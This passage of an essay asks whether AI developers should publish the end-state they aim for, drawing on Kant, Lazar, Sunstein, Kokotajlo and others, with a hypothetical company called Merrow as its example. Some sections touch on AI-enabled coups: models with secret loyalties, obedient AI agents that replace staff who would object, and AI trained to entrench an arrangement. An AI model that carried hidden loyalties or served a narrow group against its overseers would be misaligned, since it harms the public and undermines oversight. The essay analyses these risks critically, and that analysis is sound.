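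The remedy Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose only partly supports publishing end-states. They want many specific goals, set by a wider range of people, and a single end-state could easily become another north star. If the field does need one unifying goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is about as general as Merrow's mission statement.

A published aim can also show why a company is doing something that looks reckless. The LessWrong post described earlier allows that special circumstances might make it reasonable to build AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe. If Merrow wrote that it was building AGI only because less careful rivals would otherwise build it first, outsiders would know to ask what Merrow had done to persuade those rivals to stop, and whether Merrow would stop if they did.

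The premise most open to doubt is that outsiders need to know a developer's aim at all. Regulators can fine a chemical company for poisoning a river without knowing its directors' long-term goals, and they could likewise judge an AI developer by its accidents, its security and its treatment of customers. This seems right for most of a developer's daily work, where a safety framework will be more useful to a regulator than an end-state statement.

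The best reply is that a developer can make a government dependent on it through steps that are each lawful and harmless. It might advise a few ministries, then run their payrolls, then their procurement, then their planning. Each step saves money and breaks no law, so a regulator who looks only for harm has nothing to object to until the government can no longer function without the developer. If the developer had published its aim of having AI administer the state, people could have objected to the first contract.

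### What one critic did with a draft

An exchange over OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* shows how a critic can use a written aim. Before Altman published the essay in 2023, he sent a draft to Nate Soares of MIRI, who later published his line-by-line comments alongside much of the draft and the final wording.

Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be "widely and fairly shared". Soares agreed about sharing the benefits, but not access or governance, at least in the short term. He expected that early AGIs might let whoever held them overpower the rest of the world, so he compared equal access to giving every household a nuclear bomb. He also thought it was a bad idea to have a committee try to prevent the world's destruction. Altman left the sentence unchanged, but readers of Soares's comments could now see that it contained three separate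 proposals, and that someone could want the benefits shared while fearing shared access and governance.

Altman's draft also said that if the balance between the upsides and downsides of releasing models shifted, "we would significantly change our plans". Soares found this too vague and asked him to spell it out. The published version says OpenAI would significantly change its plans "around continuous deployment". Altman may have meant that all along, but a reader of the draft could have taken it as a promise to reconsider building AGI, whereas the published wording covers only how OpenAI releases what it builds.

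In the exchange, Soares also revealed some of his own end-state. He endorsed the statement that humanity should determine its own future, then explained that he read it as a reference to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Few readers would have guessed this from the statement, and many people who want humanity to determine its future would be horrified to let a machine do it.

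Overall, it seemed to Soares that Altman had adjusted some wording to allow for more views, sometimes including Soares's, but hadn't engaged with the arguments enough to change his own mind. The comments showed exactly where the two men disagreed but didn't oblige either to change his position. Stronger accountability requires someone who can impose a penalty, and whether audiences punish broken promises is a separate, empirical question.

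### The publicity principle

An organization could stick to an aim it has no right to pursue on everybody's behalf. This is the concern behind the publicity principle, the view that power is legitimate only if those who hold it can state their aims and reasons openly to the people subject to it.

Immanuel Kant gave the principle its classic form in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains, he held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the maxim, or rule, behind it is incompatible with being made public. He gave the example of a large state that plans to absorb a small neighbor separating two parts of its land. If the large state announced the plan, small states would unite against it and other powers would contest the small state's territory. The plan therefore depends on secrecy, which Kant took as a sign of injustice.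 A developer that intended to use superintelligence to disable its rivals and then decide alone how the world should be run would fail the test for much the same reason.

A plan that fails Kant's test is wrong, but a plan that passes may be wrong too. Kant noticed that a ruler with irresistible power can openly announce that he will put rebels to death, because nobody can stop him. The test therefore rules out fewer plans as the planner's power grows, which is a reason for AI developers to publish early. A developer that announced an outrageous end-state today would lose staff, customers and permits, but one that already controlled a superintelligence might be able to announce the same thing without such losses.

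The result of the test also depends on how generally someone states the plan. Police could not announce the date of a raid on the mafia without ruining it, but they can announce that they sometimes conduct surprise raids. A bad plan can also pass the test if its author describes it vaguely enough. Someone planning a coup could announce "We will make sure that AI ends up in responsible hands" without ruining the plan.

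Kant asked only whether a maxim could survive publicity before an ideal, rational public, so a developer might pass his test without publishing anything. Jeremy Bentham was more interested in actual publicity. *The principle of publicity, public use of reason and social control* (Splichal, 2002) contrasts Kant's hope that people would reason together in public with Bentham's "distrustful surveillance" of those in power. But Bentham generally favored secret ballots, because open voting could expose voters to pressure from interests opposed to the public's. If the point of publicity is to protect people from the powerful, a company with a near-monopoly on advanced AI has a weaker claim to secrecy than a four-person campaign group.

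John Rawls, the American political philosopher, added that people who use political power should justify it with reasons that all citizens, as free and equal, can reasonably be expected to endorse. Under this doctrine of public reason, a director of Merrow who believed that digital minds are the rightful successors of human beings couldn't rely on that belief to justify handing political authority to AI. The director would have to find reasons that people without the belief could share. One objection is that this requirement invites insincerity. The director might write about efficiency and keep the real motive private, in which case publication would give readers a respectable argument and a false idea of the end-state.

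Some philosophers deny that right conduct must be fit for public view. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, argued that secrecy can make an action right that would be wrong if done openly, and that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. *Publicity in morality* (Hooker, 2010) defends a publicity requirement on moral rules against Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. A developer could borrow Sidgwick's reasoning by claiming that it knows the best end-state and that the public would panic if told. The philosopher David Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the good reply that even if most people are foolish, leaders may rely on their own judgment only if they are less foolish, which depends on how they were selected. AI companies select their leaders largely for raising money and shipping products, so there isn't much reason to expect them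 to be especially wise about how humanity should live.

### The duty to explain

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) applies the publicity principle directly to AI. For Lazar, power is the ability to shape other people's options, prospects and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. To govern is to set, implement and enforce the rules by which an institution functions. Anyone who governs has to answer three questions: what is the power used for, how is it used, and who has the right to use it? A good answer to the first doesn't make up for bad answers to the others, which is why people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kindly dictator.

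One of Lazar's examples shows why secrecy undermines the right to govern. A town's residents deputize a hundred litter constables, and a computer picks them at random, tells them privately and keeps no record. The next day, somebody orders you to pick up a wrapper you didn't drop. That person may be a constable but can't prove it, and you can't check. Lazar concludes that the town has tried to grant authority and failed. Authorizing people to use power in secret is also like consenting to something without knowing what it is.

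Lazar is mainly concerned with how institutions make decisions, not with the long-run arrangement of the world. The argument needs some extending to cover end-states:

1. Organizations that are building superintelligence govern other people, or are acquiring the power to do so.
2. Governing power is legitimate only if the people subject to it can find out whether its holders are using it legitimately and have the right to it.
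3. People can't find this out without knowing what the power is ultimately for.
4. Therefore these organizations should publish the end-state they are working toward.

Lazar gives a reason to accept the step about purpose. Legitimate power is limited to the minimum needed for its justified objectives, so nobody can tell whether an organization has taken too much power without knowing its objectives. A public health agency that tracks everybody's movements may be doing its job during an epidemic but overstepping it afterward. Similarly, a developer that wants AI to stay a tool for scientists needs much less access to government systems than one that wants AI to run the government.

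An AI company gets little support from the view, held by some philosophers, that a government could be legitimate even if ordinary people had no way of knowing it. That may be true of a government with elections and courts, because its right to rule can rest on something other than people's understanding of it. Nobody elected the company, so it would have to point to some other source of authority.

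The weaker premise is that developers govern anyone, since Merrow sells software, and a bakery doesn't owe the public an account of its ideal society. Lazar answers that private companies already govern a good deal of digital life, for example by deciding which speech to remove and by enforcing copyright on behalf of states. Customers' clicking "I agree" doesn't settle the matter, because their choices burden people who didn't agree, and consent counts for little when there is no reasonable alternative. These examples justify explaining today's decisions, such as which requests a model refuses, but they don't by themselves establish a duty to disclose plans for 2045.

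On Lazar's own terms, I think, people must be able to withdraw an authorization as well as give it, and this closes the gap.

 

If superintelligence could make its owner impossible to remove, the owner should ask people for authorization before acquiring it, and people can't authorize an end-state they haven't heard of.

Lazar requires companies to explain only enough for a reasonably competent citizen to tell whether the companies' power is legitimate, not every technical detail. Some explanations can go privately to elected representatives, as with military operations. A developer could therefore keep a security plan from the public while publishing a description of the kind of world the plan is meant to protect.

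### Informed, consulted or asked

Publishing an end-state informs people, which is much less than getting their consent. If a mayor announces that the city will demolish your street, you know about the plan, but you haven't agreed to it. The mayor might then consult the residents, listen carefully and demolish the street anyway. The city would have asked for their consent only if they, or a body entitled to act for them, could have stopped the demolition.

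Merrow would inform people by posting its specific draft online. It would consult them if it invited comments and kept the final decision for itself, as Altman did with Soares. Merrow goes further by offering the plan to a legislature and promising to abandon it if the legislature rejects it, but only for the citizens that legislature represents. People in other countries would still only be informed.

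This is a serious objection to the argument from legitimacy. Publishing an end-state could even make matters worse, because a developer might treat a lack of protest as approval even if most people hadn't read the document or saw no way to influence it. The best reply is that information is necessary for consent but not sufficient. A legislature that votes on AI policy without knowing what developers are aiming for is like the town that appointed its constables in secret. So the argument supports publishing, but a developer that relies on it also has a duty to say who can refuse.

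### Resistance to capture

The third argument is more practical. It concerns what happens inside an organization when a founder, an investor or a government tries to turn it to private ends:

1. A narrow group that wants to divert an organization needs other people to help or at least to look away.
2. Those people are more likely to resist if they can recognize the diversion and know that others recognize it too.
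3. A specific, public end-state gives them a shared standard for recognizing it.
4. Therefore publishing an end-state makes capture harder.

Suppose Merrow's chief executive tells a team to train a model that answers only to the president's office, and to leave the project's computing power out of the figures sent to the inspectorate. If Merrow has published only its mission statement, the chief executive can tell an uneasy engineer that a strong president is good for all people, and the engineer can object only with a personal opinion. If Merrow has published the specific draft, the engineer can point to its promise to publish figures. A colleague can cite the same promise, a director can raise it at a board meeting, and an official can ask why the figures don't add up.

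A confidential memo to staff wouldn't work as well as a published promise, even if it contained the same words. Luban distinguishes general knowledge, where everybody knows something, from mutual knowledge, where everybody also knows that the others know it. Forty engineers who refuse an order together may stop the project, but one who refuses alone may lose their job, so each needs some confidence that the other thirty-nine have read the promise and understand it the same way.

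Public statements can also constrain the leaders who make them. Jon Elster, a political theorist, argues that speakers who adopt an impartial argument because it suits them will look opportunistic if they drop it once it no longer does. They may even come to believe it. But the evidence is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Daniel Naurin on industry lobbyists in the European Union, who made more self-interested arguments in public than behind closed doors. People expect lobbyists to speak for their clients, though, and a company that has promised to benefit humanity has led its audience to expect something different.

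The premise that a captor needs human help may not stay true, as Ball's point about soldiers suggests. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns of AI workers loyal to an institution's leaders, models with secret loyalties that others cannot detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities. An engineer's misgivings will not stop a chief executive who can give the job to obedient AI agents instead. A public standard is therefore most useful while developers still depend on human staff. After that, it helps only if outsiders can inspect the models and stop their use.

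### Secret projects

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, describes how secrecy could leave fewer people able to resist. He guessed at the time that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected leaders to keep AGI secret for longer while using it to build more powerful systems, partly because they would fear a public backlash and rivals racing harder. A few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

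He also explains why leaders with bad intentions would want the president on their side. If they hid the project from the White House, a whistleblower could get it shut down. If the president was involved and believed secrecy was protecting the country from China, he would regard the same whistleblower as a traitor. A shared public standard could help, because an employee who reveals that a company is violating its published aim is harder to portray as disloyal to the company.

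Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that foreign governments would learn secrets kept from the public. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from Stalin. He wants chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. He also wants companies to publish their best internal test results once models reach a certain level, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models, and let employees criticize the company's safety case (its argument that its models are safe) without prior approval.

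Most of these measures would reveal what AI can do and how safe it is, rather than what it is for. But several of the decisions Kokotajlo expects a small group to face concern the end-state, such as whom the AI should obey if the government and the company's leaders disagree, and whether it should refuse orders and alert the public if its makers become corrupt. An organization that had already answered these questions publicly would find it harder to settle them in its own favor during a crisis.

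Total research transparency, in which nearly all AI research is open to the public, would go further. Its supporters think it would make secret loyalties very difficult to hide, because outsiders could trace each step of a model's training. If government auditors instead saw the records and published only edited reports, there would be more room for them to overlook a bias they shared. But even with complete records, readers would need to know what the developer was aiming for. If the records showed that Merrow had trained a model to defer to the defense ministry, for example, readers would still need Merrow's stated aim to know whether this was part of its plan or a departure from it.

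### A captor with an editor's password

An investor who gained control of Merrow could defeat its public standard by deleting the one-fifth limit from the website within days. The best reply is that the deletion would itself raise the alarm. Old copies would survive, employees could see which sentence had disappeared, and the investor would have to explain why the company no longer minded one country controlling more than a fifth. Someone who took over an organization with no published end-state could change its aims without having to delete or explain anything.

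This reply works against a sudden rewrite, but less well against an owner who changes the statement gradually. Merrow's new owner could leave the limit in place and redefine "the most capable AI" until it covered almost nothing, or add a few reasonable-looking words each year. The change to Altman's sentence about OpenAI's plans involved only three words, and outsiders know about it because Soares published the earlier version. To guard against such changes, an organization could keep every version public, announce amendments some months before they take effect, give reasons for each one, and require somebody outside the company to approve the most important. A statement without any of these protections still gives staff a standard, but the owner can change that standard.

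The argument also offers little protection against a narrow group that wrote the statement itself. If Merrow's founders always intended to rule, they could publish that intention and be caught, or publish a false one. A false statement would mislead people for a while, but it would also create a record that the founders would have to keep contradicting. That record offers some protection, provided people notice the contradictions before the founders gain the irresistible power that Kant described.

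### Safety organizations and decisive acts

Safety organizations also need other people's trust, and Richard Ngo and Andrew Critch have both argued that they could lose that trust by choosing the wrong strategy. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) argues that the AI safety community's strategies tend to make it seek power, whatever its members' motives. It raises money, places people in governments and companies, and tries to influence who controls AI, and others notice and push back. Ngo therefore wants the community to put more weight on legitimacy, for example by informing the public and supporting ways to keep power from becoming concentrated. A safety organization that published its end-state would give suspicious outsiders something to examine besides its growing influence. Publishing might also confirm their suspicions if the end-state were a permanent global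 authority run by people like the organization's own staff.

Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, objects to AI developers planning a unilateral "pivotal act", a single decisive step that prevents anyone from building dangerous AI, such as using one's own AGI to disable everybody else's hardware. He argues that such a plan gives other developers and governments good reason to fear the group behind it, which makes cooperation harder and racing and conflict more likely. He adds that even if the world needs to stop dangerous projects, it doesn't follow that an AGI developer should do it alone. The developer could show governments what it had learned and let them act.

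Soares made the opposing case in comments to Altman. He agreed that people shouldn't try to control the world behind closed doors, but he would endorse building defensive technology that way to buy time. Ideally governments would do this, since they are at least partly legitimate. If governments failed to respond to somebody building a superweapon, he thought it acceptable for others to build something to thwart it, as long as they didn't create a great risk themselves. He added that people who believe they aren't creating such a risk are often wrong.

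Kant's test seems to favor Critch, because a group that announced a unilateral act would probably provoke others to prevent it. But announcing a raid on the mafia would also ruin the raid, and Luban suggests that a plan's need for secrecy counts against it only if the people who would stop it have morally justifiable grounds for doing so. Reckless developers who only wanted to keep their products would not have such grounds, but billions of people who objected to a few strangers deciding their future would. A safety organization planning a decisive act would therefore have to explain how it could stop the developers without overruling everyone else.

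## The arguments against publishing

An organization can accept that it owes people an explanation and still have reasons not to publish the end-state it is aiming for. It may have picked the wrong end-state, or it may depend on allies who want a different one. Its statement may serve mainly as an advertisement, or may give ideas to people who want to control AI themselves. These objections are independent, and they don't all apply to the same kinds of statement.

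### Nobody knows the right end-state

The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's essay on viatopia, objects to utopian targets because past ones have aged badly. Since Plato's *Republic*, writers have described ideal societies that now look quite dystopian, and each generation has confidently held views that its descendants found obviously mistaken. MacAskill expects any utopia designed today to age just as badly. In a footnote to another version of the essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he adds that the record is bad even without counting the atrocities people have committed for utopian ideals.

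The record is a little less damning than he suggests, because people remember the utopias that look monstrous and stop noticing the ones that came true, such as a country without slavery or one where every adult can vote. But each of those was a single demand, and a complete blueprint is much riskier. Suppose a blueprint has a 95 percent chance of being right about each feature of its ideal society, independently of the others. The chance that it is right about everything is about 77 percent with five features and about 36 percent with twenty.

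A mistaken target does little harm if people can drop it, so the danger depends largely on how a target might cause lock-in. Imagine that governments adopt Merrow's one-fifth limit on computing power, which Merrow intended as a safeguard and never meant to be permanent. Five organizations end up with a fifth each. Suppliers build data centers to fit the limit, and the five train their models to protect the arrangement. Fifteen years later, economists find that five equal holders collude easily and that twenty would have been much safer. By then the five have the money, the lawyers and the AI to defend their shares.

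The people who defended older institutions eventually retired, and their successors reinterpreted what they inherited. AI systems trained to protect an arrangement might never be replaced by successors who reinterpret it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) has a similar worry about law. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he argues that a legal culture that reached a "theoretical end-state" might become too rigid, because its views on everything would already be settled. American lawyers once disputed that sex discrimination is like race discrimination, but most now accept it. Judges who had committed to a complete theory of equality before that change might have been unable to adopt the new view.

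In the Merrow story, however, the five holders became entrenched because governments adopted the limit and companies built around it, not because Merrow published it. A developer with enough power could impose the same limit without announcing it, and then economists would have had no chance to find the flaw while the limit existed only on paper. Publishing does make a plan somewhat harder to abandon, since people join Merrow because they like the plan, and leaders hate to admit that they were wrong. That is a good reason not to announce an end-state as final, but a much weaker reason not to circulate a draft.

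### Could anyone publish viatopia?

MacAskill does want organizations to have a stated direction. He thinks some "sufficiently-specified" conception of viatopia should guide people through the arrival of superintelligence, and he compares aiming for it to lost adventurers heading for higher ground to survey the terrain. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, an ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also wants this society to keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values and let better arguments win over time.

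Merrow could publish this list as it stands and tell readers almost nothing, because hardly anyone opposes abundance or reflection. MacAskill's precise definition doesn't help much. A society counts as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which is defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If that outcome scores 100 and a worthless future scores 0, a viatopia needs an expected score of at least 50. A society with a 60 percent chance of 100 and a 40 percent chance of 0 has an expected score of 60, so it qualifies, although it fails the list's requirement of very low catastrophic risk. A society certain to score 45 doesn't qualify, although many people would much prefer to live in it. Nobody can measure these values well enough to check whether Merrow is moving toward a viatopia.

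Merrow would have to turn the list into arrangements that could be controversial, such as who may close off an option and who runs the public deliberation. For example, MacAskill wants viatopian structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which is itself a mild form of lock-in. This may be wise, as it is for a constitution to make abolishing elections hard, but the people it will bind have good reason to read the terms first. He also mentions Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals, nobody may impose one on others and anyone may leave. Someone has to protect the right to leave, and they must be stronger than any community that wants to stop people from leaving.

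One reader of the essay objected to its use of "we", arguing that people who can't agree on anything significant are unlikely to choose a direction together. Another asked whether society should remain a viatopia forever and never settle on a final answer. If so, viatopia would itself be an end-state, a lasting arrangement designed to keep questions open. Even if viatopia is temporary, Merrow still has plenty to disclose. So MacAskill's argument supports publishing an aim with few fixed features and saying which ones are fixed.

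### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on ends

People often cooperate by setting aside their ultimate aims. Sunstein calls the result an incompletely theorized agreement. In the form that interests him most, people agree on a particular outcome and a modest reason for it without agreeing on fundamental principles. For example, different people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they feel an obligation to nature, because species keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure plant may provide a medicine.

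He gives the example of the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to the amount of crime prevented. The commission gave up on a general theory and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

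Sunstein thinks such agreements let people make decisions while they still disagree about principles, and spare them from needlessly attacking one another's deepest commitments. He thinks they also make defeat easier to accept. Losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has ruled out their larger view and they may win next time.

*Bridging the Gap* (2021) applies the idea to AI. It suggests that researchers worried about present harms and those worried about far more advanced systems could support the same policies on military AI, disinformation and technology that manipulates what people see and believe.

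Suppose a legislature of 100 members is debating a safety rule that would bar anyone from training a more capable model until outside evaluators can reliably detect deception in the previous one. Thirty-five members want humans to remain the most capable beings on Earth forever, and see the rule as a step toward a permanent ban on superintelligence. Thirty want superintelligence to run hospitals, then courts, then governments, and see the rule as a way to get there without an accident. The remaining thirty-five want no rule. The rule passes by 65 votes to 35. It would have received only 35 votes if its sponsors had added a preamble calling it a step toward a permanent ban, and only 30 if the preamble had called it a step toward government by AI, so it would have failed in either case.

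The agreement comes under strain once the evaluators succeed, because the thirty want to go ahead and the thirty-five start looking for a reason to make the test harder. *Bridging the Gap* recognizes that these agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out where they will break down, and that a quick agreement on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better one.

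Superintelligence also weakens Sunstein's point about losing. A person who loses a free speech case can bring another, but members who wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence really might lose the world, because they can't win the argument next time if somebody has already built it.

Publishing also might not break the agreement. The people in Sunstein's examples don't hide their reasons. A conservationist can write a book about humanity's duty to God's creation and still vote for the same law as an atheist who wants new medicines, because the law doesn't require either of them to endorse the other's reasons. The groups in the legislature could each publish an end-state and keep both out of the rule. Some members might leave the coalition when they learned whom they were helping, but with 65 votes it could lose fourteen and still have a majority. A coalition with only one or two votes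 to spare has a stronger reason not to publish, although its opponents could fairly complain that members didn't know what they were helping to bring about.

Sunstein developed his argument mainly for judges, who have many cases to decide and lack an elected legislature's authority. He sees no taboo on grand theories in democratic politics, where they have inspired movements such as environmentalism and the women's rights movement. Like a court, an AI company lacks a legislature's mandate from voters, which gives it a reason not to impose its theory of the good society on everyone. But if the company is already acting on such a theory, withholding it from the public doesn't make the company more modest.

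### Useful vagueness

A safety rule without a stated purpose specifies conduct but not the goal it serves. Merrow's mission statement gives a goal without specifying conduct, so people can agree that AI should be good for everyone while disagreeing about every practical consequence. Such agreements can also be useful. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) points out that people who write constitutions rely on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" and leave later generations to work out what they require.

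The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg made a broader defense of vagueness in 1984, arguing that people in organizations have several, often conflicting goals and that clear communication isn't always the most effective. Cappellaro and colleagues (2023), who reviewed research on ambiguity in organizations, describe three purposes Eisenberg saw for "strategic ambiguity", the deliberate use of statements that people can interpret in different ways. It helps people with different views work together, because each can interpret a shared goal in their own way. It helps an organization change, because members keep a sense of continuity while the goal shifts. And it protects people in privileged positions, because they can deny that they meant an inconvenient interpretation.

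Merrow's vague draft could both hold a diverse staff together and help the directors avoid blame. An engineer who hopes to cure cancer and an investor who hopes to own half the economy can both support AI that "benefits everyone". If the company changes direction, neither can prove that it broke its word. Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons led the directors to choose the phrase.

The evidence suggests that vagueness works better at first than later. *Strategic ambiguity* (Selivanovskikh, Giardino and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 empirical studies and found early benefits such as wider participation and temporary consensus, but mistrust, fragmentation and indecision when leaders stayed vague for a long time. During one hospital merger, for example, ambiguity initially reduced conflict, but people later became frustrated because they didn't know how the hospital would allocate its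 resources. *The Double Edge of Ambiguity in Strategic Planning* (Abdallah and Langley, 2014) found a similar pattern. An ambiguous plan at first encouraged people to act on their own interpretations, but their actions eventually contradicted one another and overextended the organization.

A review of published studies like these can't establish how often vagueness fails, and hospitals differ from AI developers. But a developer's staff should worry about when a postponed disagreement would surface. A hospital may face a miserable year of renegotiation, but Merrow's engineers might not discover what the chief executive meant by "everyone" until the company had a superintelligence, when they would have much less power to object.

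### End-states as advertising

Vague visions can also bring in money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes "deep hype", a form of overpromising in which promoters predict that civilization will be transformed at some undefined time. Deep hype can continue for decades because nobody can check the promise yet, whereas ordinary hype is short-lived because people soon find out whether the product works.

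Belsunces Gonçalves argues that a company promising a narrow technology, such as a better insulin, has failed if patients' health doesn't improve, whereas a company promising AGI can revise what AGI means, what it will do and when it will arrive. The vagueness also widens the market, since a general, a hospital director and a shipping magnate can each imagine a different benefit. In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion while researchers still disagreed about what AGI was.

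These visions can also bring authority, because legislators may consult the people who describe the future convincingly about how to govern it. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that predictions of catastrophe serve this purpose as well as predictions of abundance do, because they make technology leaders look like responsible guardians. Worldcoin, one of Sam Altman's ventures, for example, offers identity and financial infrastructure for a world full of AI, so Altman could profit both from building advanced AI and from dealing with its consequences.

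The paper interprets public statements and doesn't test why investors spent their money, so it can't separate the effect of grand visions from that of popular products. It also calls AGI "almost entirely speculative", which is harder to defend now that OpenAI relies heavily on AI agents in its own research. But the point about incentives doesn't depend on AGI being impossible, since people sold worthless railway shares even though railways were real.

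In September 2026, the Associated Press asked what AI companies had to gain by warning that their own systems could endanger humanity. Its report, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), pointed to the approaching midterm elections, the companies' expected stock market listings and their wish to influence AI regulation. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of existential risk was drawing attention away from existing dangers, such as military systems that use AI to kill people. Anthropic responded that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI noted that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

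A statement can be true even if the speaker gains from making it. People who sell fire extinguishers profit from warnings about fire, but the danger is real. Readers can look for several other signs that a statement is more than promotion.

One sign that a statement is sincere is that it puts off somebody the company needs. Merrow's one-fifth limit rules out a monopoly, so some investors will pay less for its shares. A statement written only for publicity would have left the limit out. It's also a good sign if the company tells different audiences the same thing. If Merrow told diplomats that it might have to stop building AI, then showed investors revenue forecasts in which it never stopped, it would be misleading at least one group. A sincere statement should also discuss the company's own power, which Zuckerberg's essay largely avoids, and some of it should be testable soon, like Merrow's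 promise to go to its legislature by 2029.

None of this proves sincerity, because an insincere company might accept a small loss now for a better reputation later. OpenAI presumably lost something by pausing. But as ABC News reports, OpenAI and Anthropic were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed capital. The pause could have been both a real precaution and good publicity.

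Companies that kept their detailed end-states private would still advertise by talking about curing diseases and making everyone rich, and readers would have nothing more specific to compare that talk with.

### Giving people ideas

*Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, a 2022 LessWrong post, argues that the public shouldn't understand the choice of an end-state too well. An "exfohazard" is information that leads to bad outcomes if a large part of society knows it. Any technique precise enough to make an AI pursue everyone's flourishing would also allow someone to make it pursue anything else, including the eternal torture of a hated group. As people get better at controlling AI, the outcome therefore depends more on who controls it.

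The post's author trusts almost nobody to choose AI's values. Governments would want national supremacy, companies would want revenue, and the public has a long history of supporting cruelty to minorities. If these people understood the situation, they might ask "aligned to whose preferences?" and choose their own. The author would therefore tell the public that advanced AI is dangerous, which should be enough to win support for regulation, but not that it could impose its controller's values on everyone. Publishing an end-state that specifies who will hold power would reveal that possibility.

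The author thinks a small group of thoughtful, altruistic people, probably from the LessWrong community, should decide. The author argues that the struggle to win and keep power corrupts people, rather than power itself, so a group that acquired control of AI without that struggle might remain decent. One commenter replied that people evolved to believe they wouldn't abuse power because believing it helps them convince others. The author concedes that the community is as vulnerable to power-seekers as any other group. This makes secrecy a bad idea even on the post's own assumptions, because outsiders who don't know what the group is choosing can't notice when a power-seeker has taken it over.

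Some systems may be harder to redirect than the post assumes. Another commenter argued that AI trained on human writing might be fairly safe without letting its owner direct it toward whatever goal they chose. But the basic worry is reasonable, since some people would use superintelligence to dominate everyone else if they could.

The weaker assumption is that they won't think of it themselves. Even at the time, a reader doubted that governments and militaries would overlook the possibility until AGI arrived, and suggested that officials who were going to take over the leading projects should think about alignment first. By 2026, the possibility is widely known. Altman has attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI, the US Department of Defense has fought Anthropic over access to Claude, and Zuckerberg has published a long essay on whose goals superintelligence should serve. Merrow's website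 is unlikely to give a dictator the idea of using AI to stay in power. It is much more likely to inform the ordinary citizens who would have to resist him.

Some details could still help a thief or a usurper, such as which employees can change a model's goals and how they prove their identity. Merrow can keep those secret and still publish what kind of world it wants. Announcing the one-fifth limit might also provoke a government, but that danger comes from the particular plan, not from the public knowing that somebody will have to choose.

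### Which statements to avoid

Only one of these objections, the fear of giving people ideas, counts against publishing any end-state, and it is much weaker now that the question of who will control AI is already public. The case against utopias applies mainly to an end-state presented as final, especially one with many fixed parts. A developer can largely answer this objection by marking its end-state as a draft and saying how others can change it.

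Specific statements strain alliances most. The damage is greatest when one member tries to make the others sign its end-state, and much smaller when each member publishes its own and they share only a rule. The advertising objection applies most to vague visions, which are easier to sell and harder to prove wrong. It also applies to unilateral statements, because a company that appoints itself to describe everyone's future gains authority that nobody gave it. It would gain less if someone else could reject the plan.

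No wording satisfies both an ally who wants fewer details and a skeptic who wants more. Merrow could reduce the conflict by being precise about what it will do in the next few years and tentative about the world after that. For instance, it could promise to submit its one-fifth limit to the legislature while admitting that it doesn't know whether one-fifth is right.

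## Models of when a public commitment binds

Merrow can promise today to submit its one-fifth limit to the legislature, but the promise is worth little unless Merrow will still want to keep it in 2029, or will have to. Economists and political scientists have built simple models of when people keep their word and when others have reason to believe them. Most of these models are about governments, sellers or countries in a crisis, so they can't predict what an AI company will do, but they are useful for working out what would make a promise last.

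### Good plans that stop being good

Suppose everyone agrees that nobody should live on a certain flood plain, and the government announces that it will never build levees there. If people build houses anyway, the levees become worth their cost, and a government that cares about its citizens will build them. People foresee this, so they build the houses. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) used this example to explain time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best today stops being best when it is time to carry it out.

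They proved the general point using a model with two periods. The government chooses a policy for each period, and people's decisions in the first period depend on what they expect in the second. At the start, the second policy matters both for its direct effects and for its influence on what people do beforehand. By the second period, people have already acted, so only the direct effects matter. The government will therefore choose a different policy than it would have at the start, unless people's earlier decisions didn't depend on the policy or made no difference to the result.

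Merrow has promised to stop training new models if two of its three evaluators can't detect deception in the latest one. Much of the benefit comes before any such report, as careful engineers join the company and legislators hold off on harsher rules. Suppose Merrow gains 60 from this trust and would lose 40 by stopping. Making the promise and keeping it leaves Merrow 20 better off. But when the bad report arrives, Merrow already has the 60 and can avoid losing 40 by continuing to train. If the engineers and legislators expect this, they won't trust Merrow, and it gets nothing. Merrow would therefore do better if it were unable to break its promise.

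The problem can arise even without selfish or shortsighted directors, though they would make it worse. Kydland and Prescott found it in a model where the government shares the public's goals and considers the whole future. So it isn't enough for a developer to hire decent people and let them decide each question on its merits.

### What costless words can reveal

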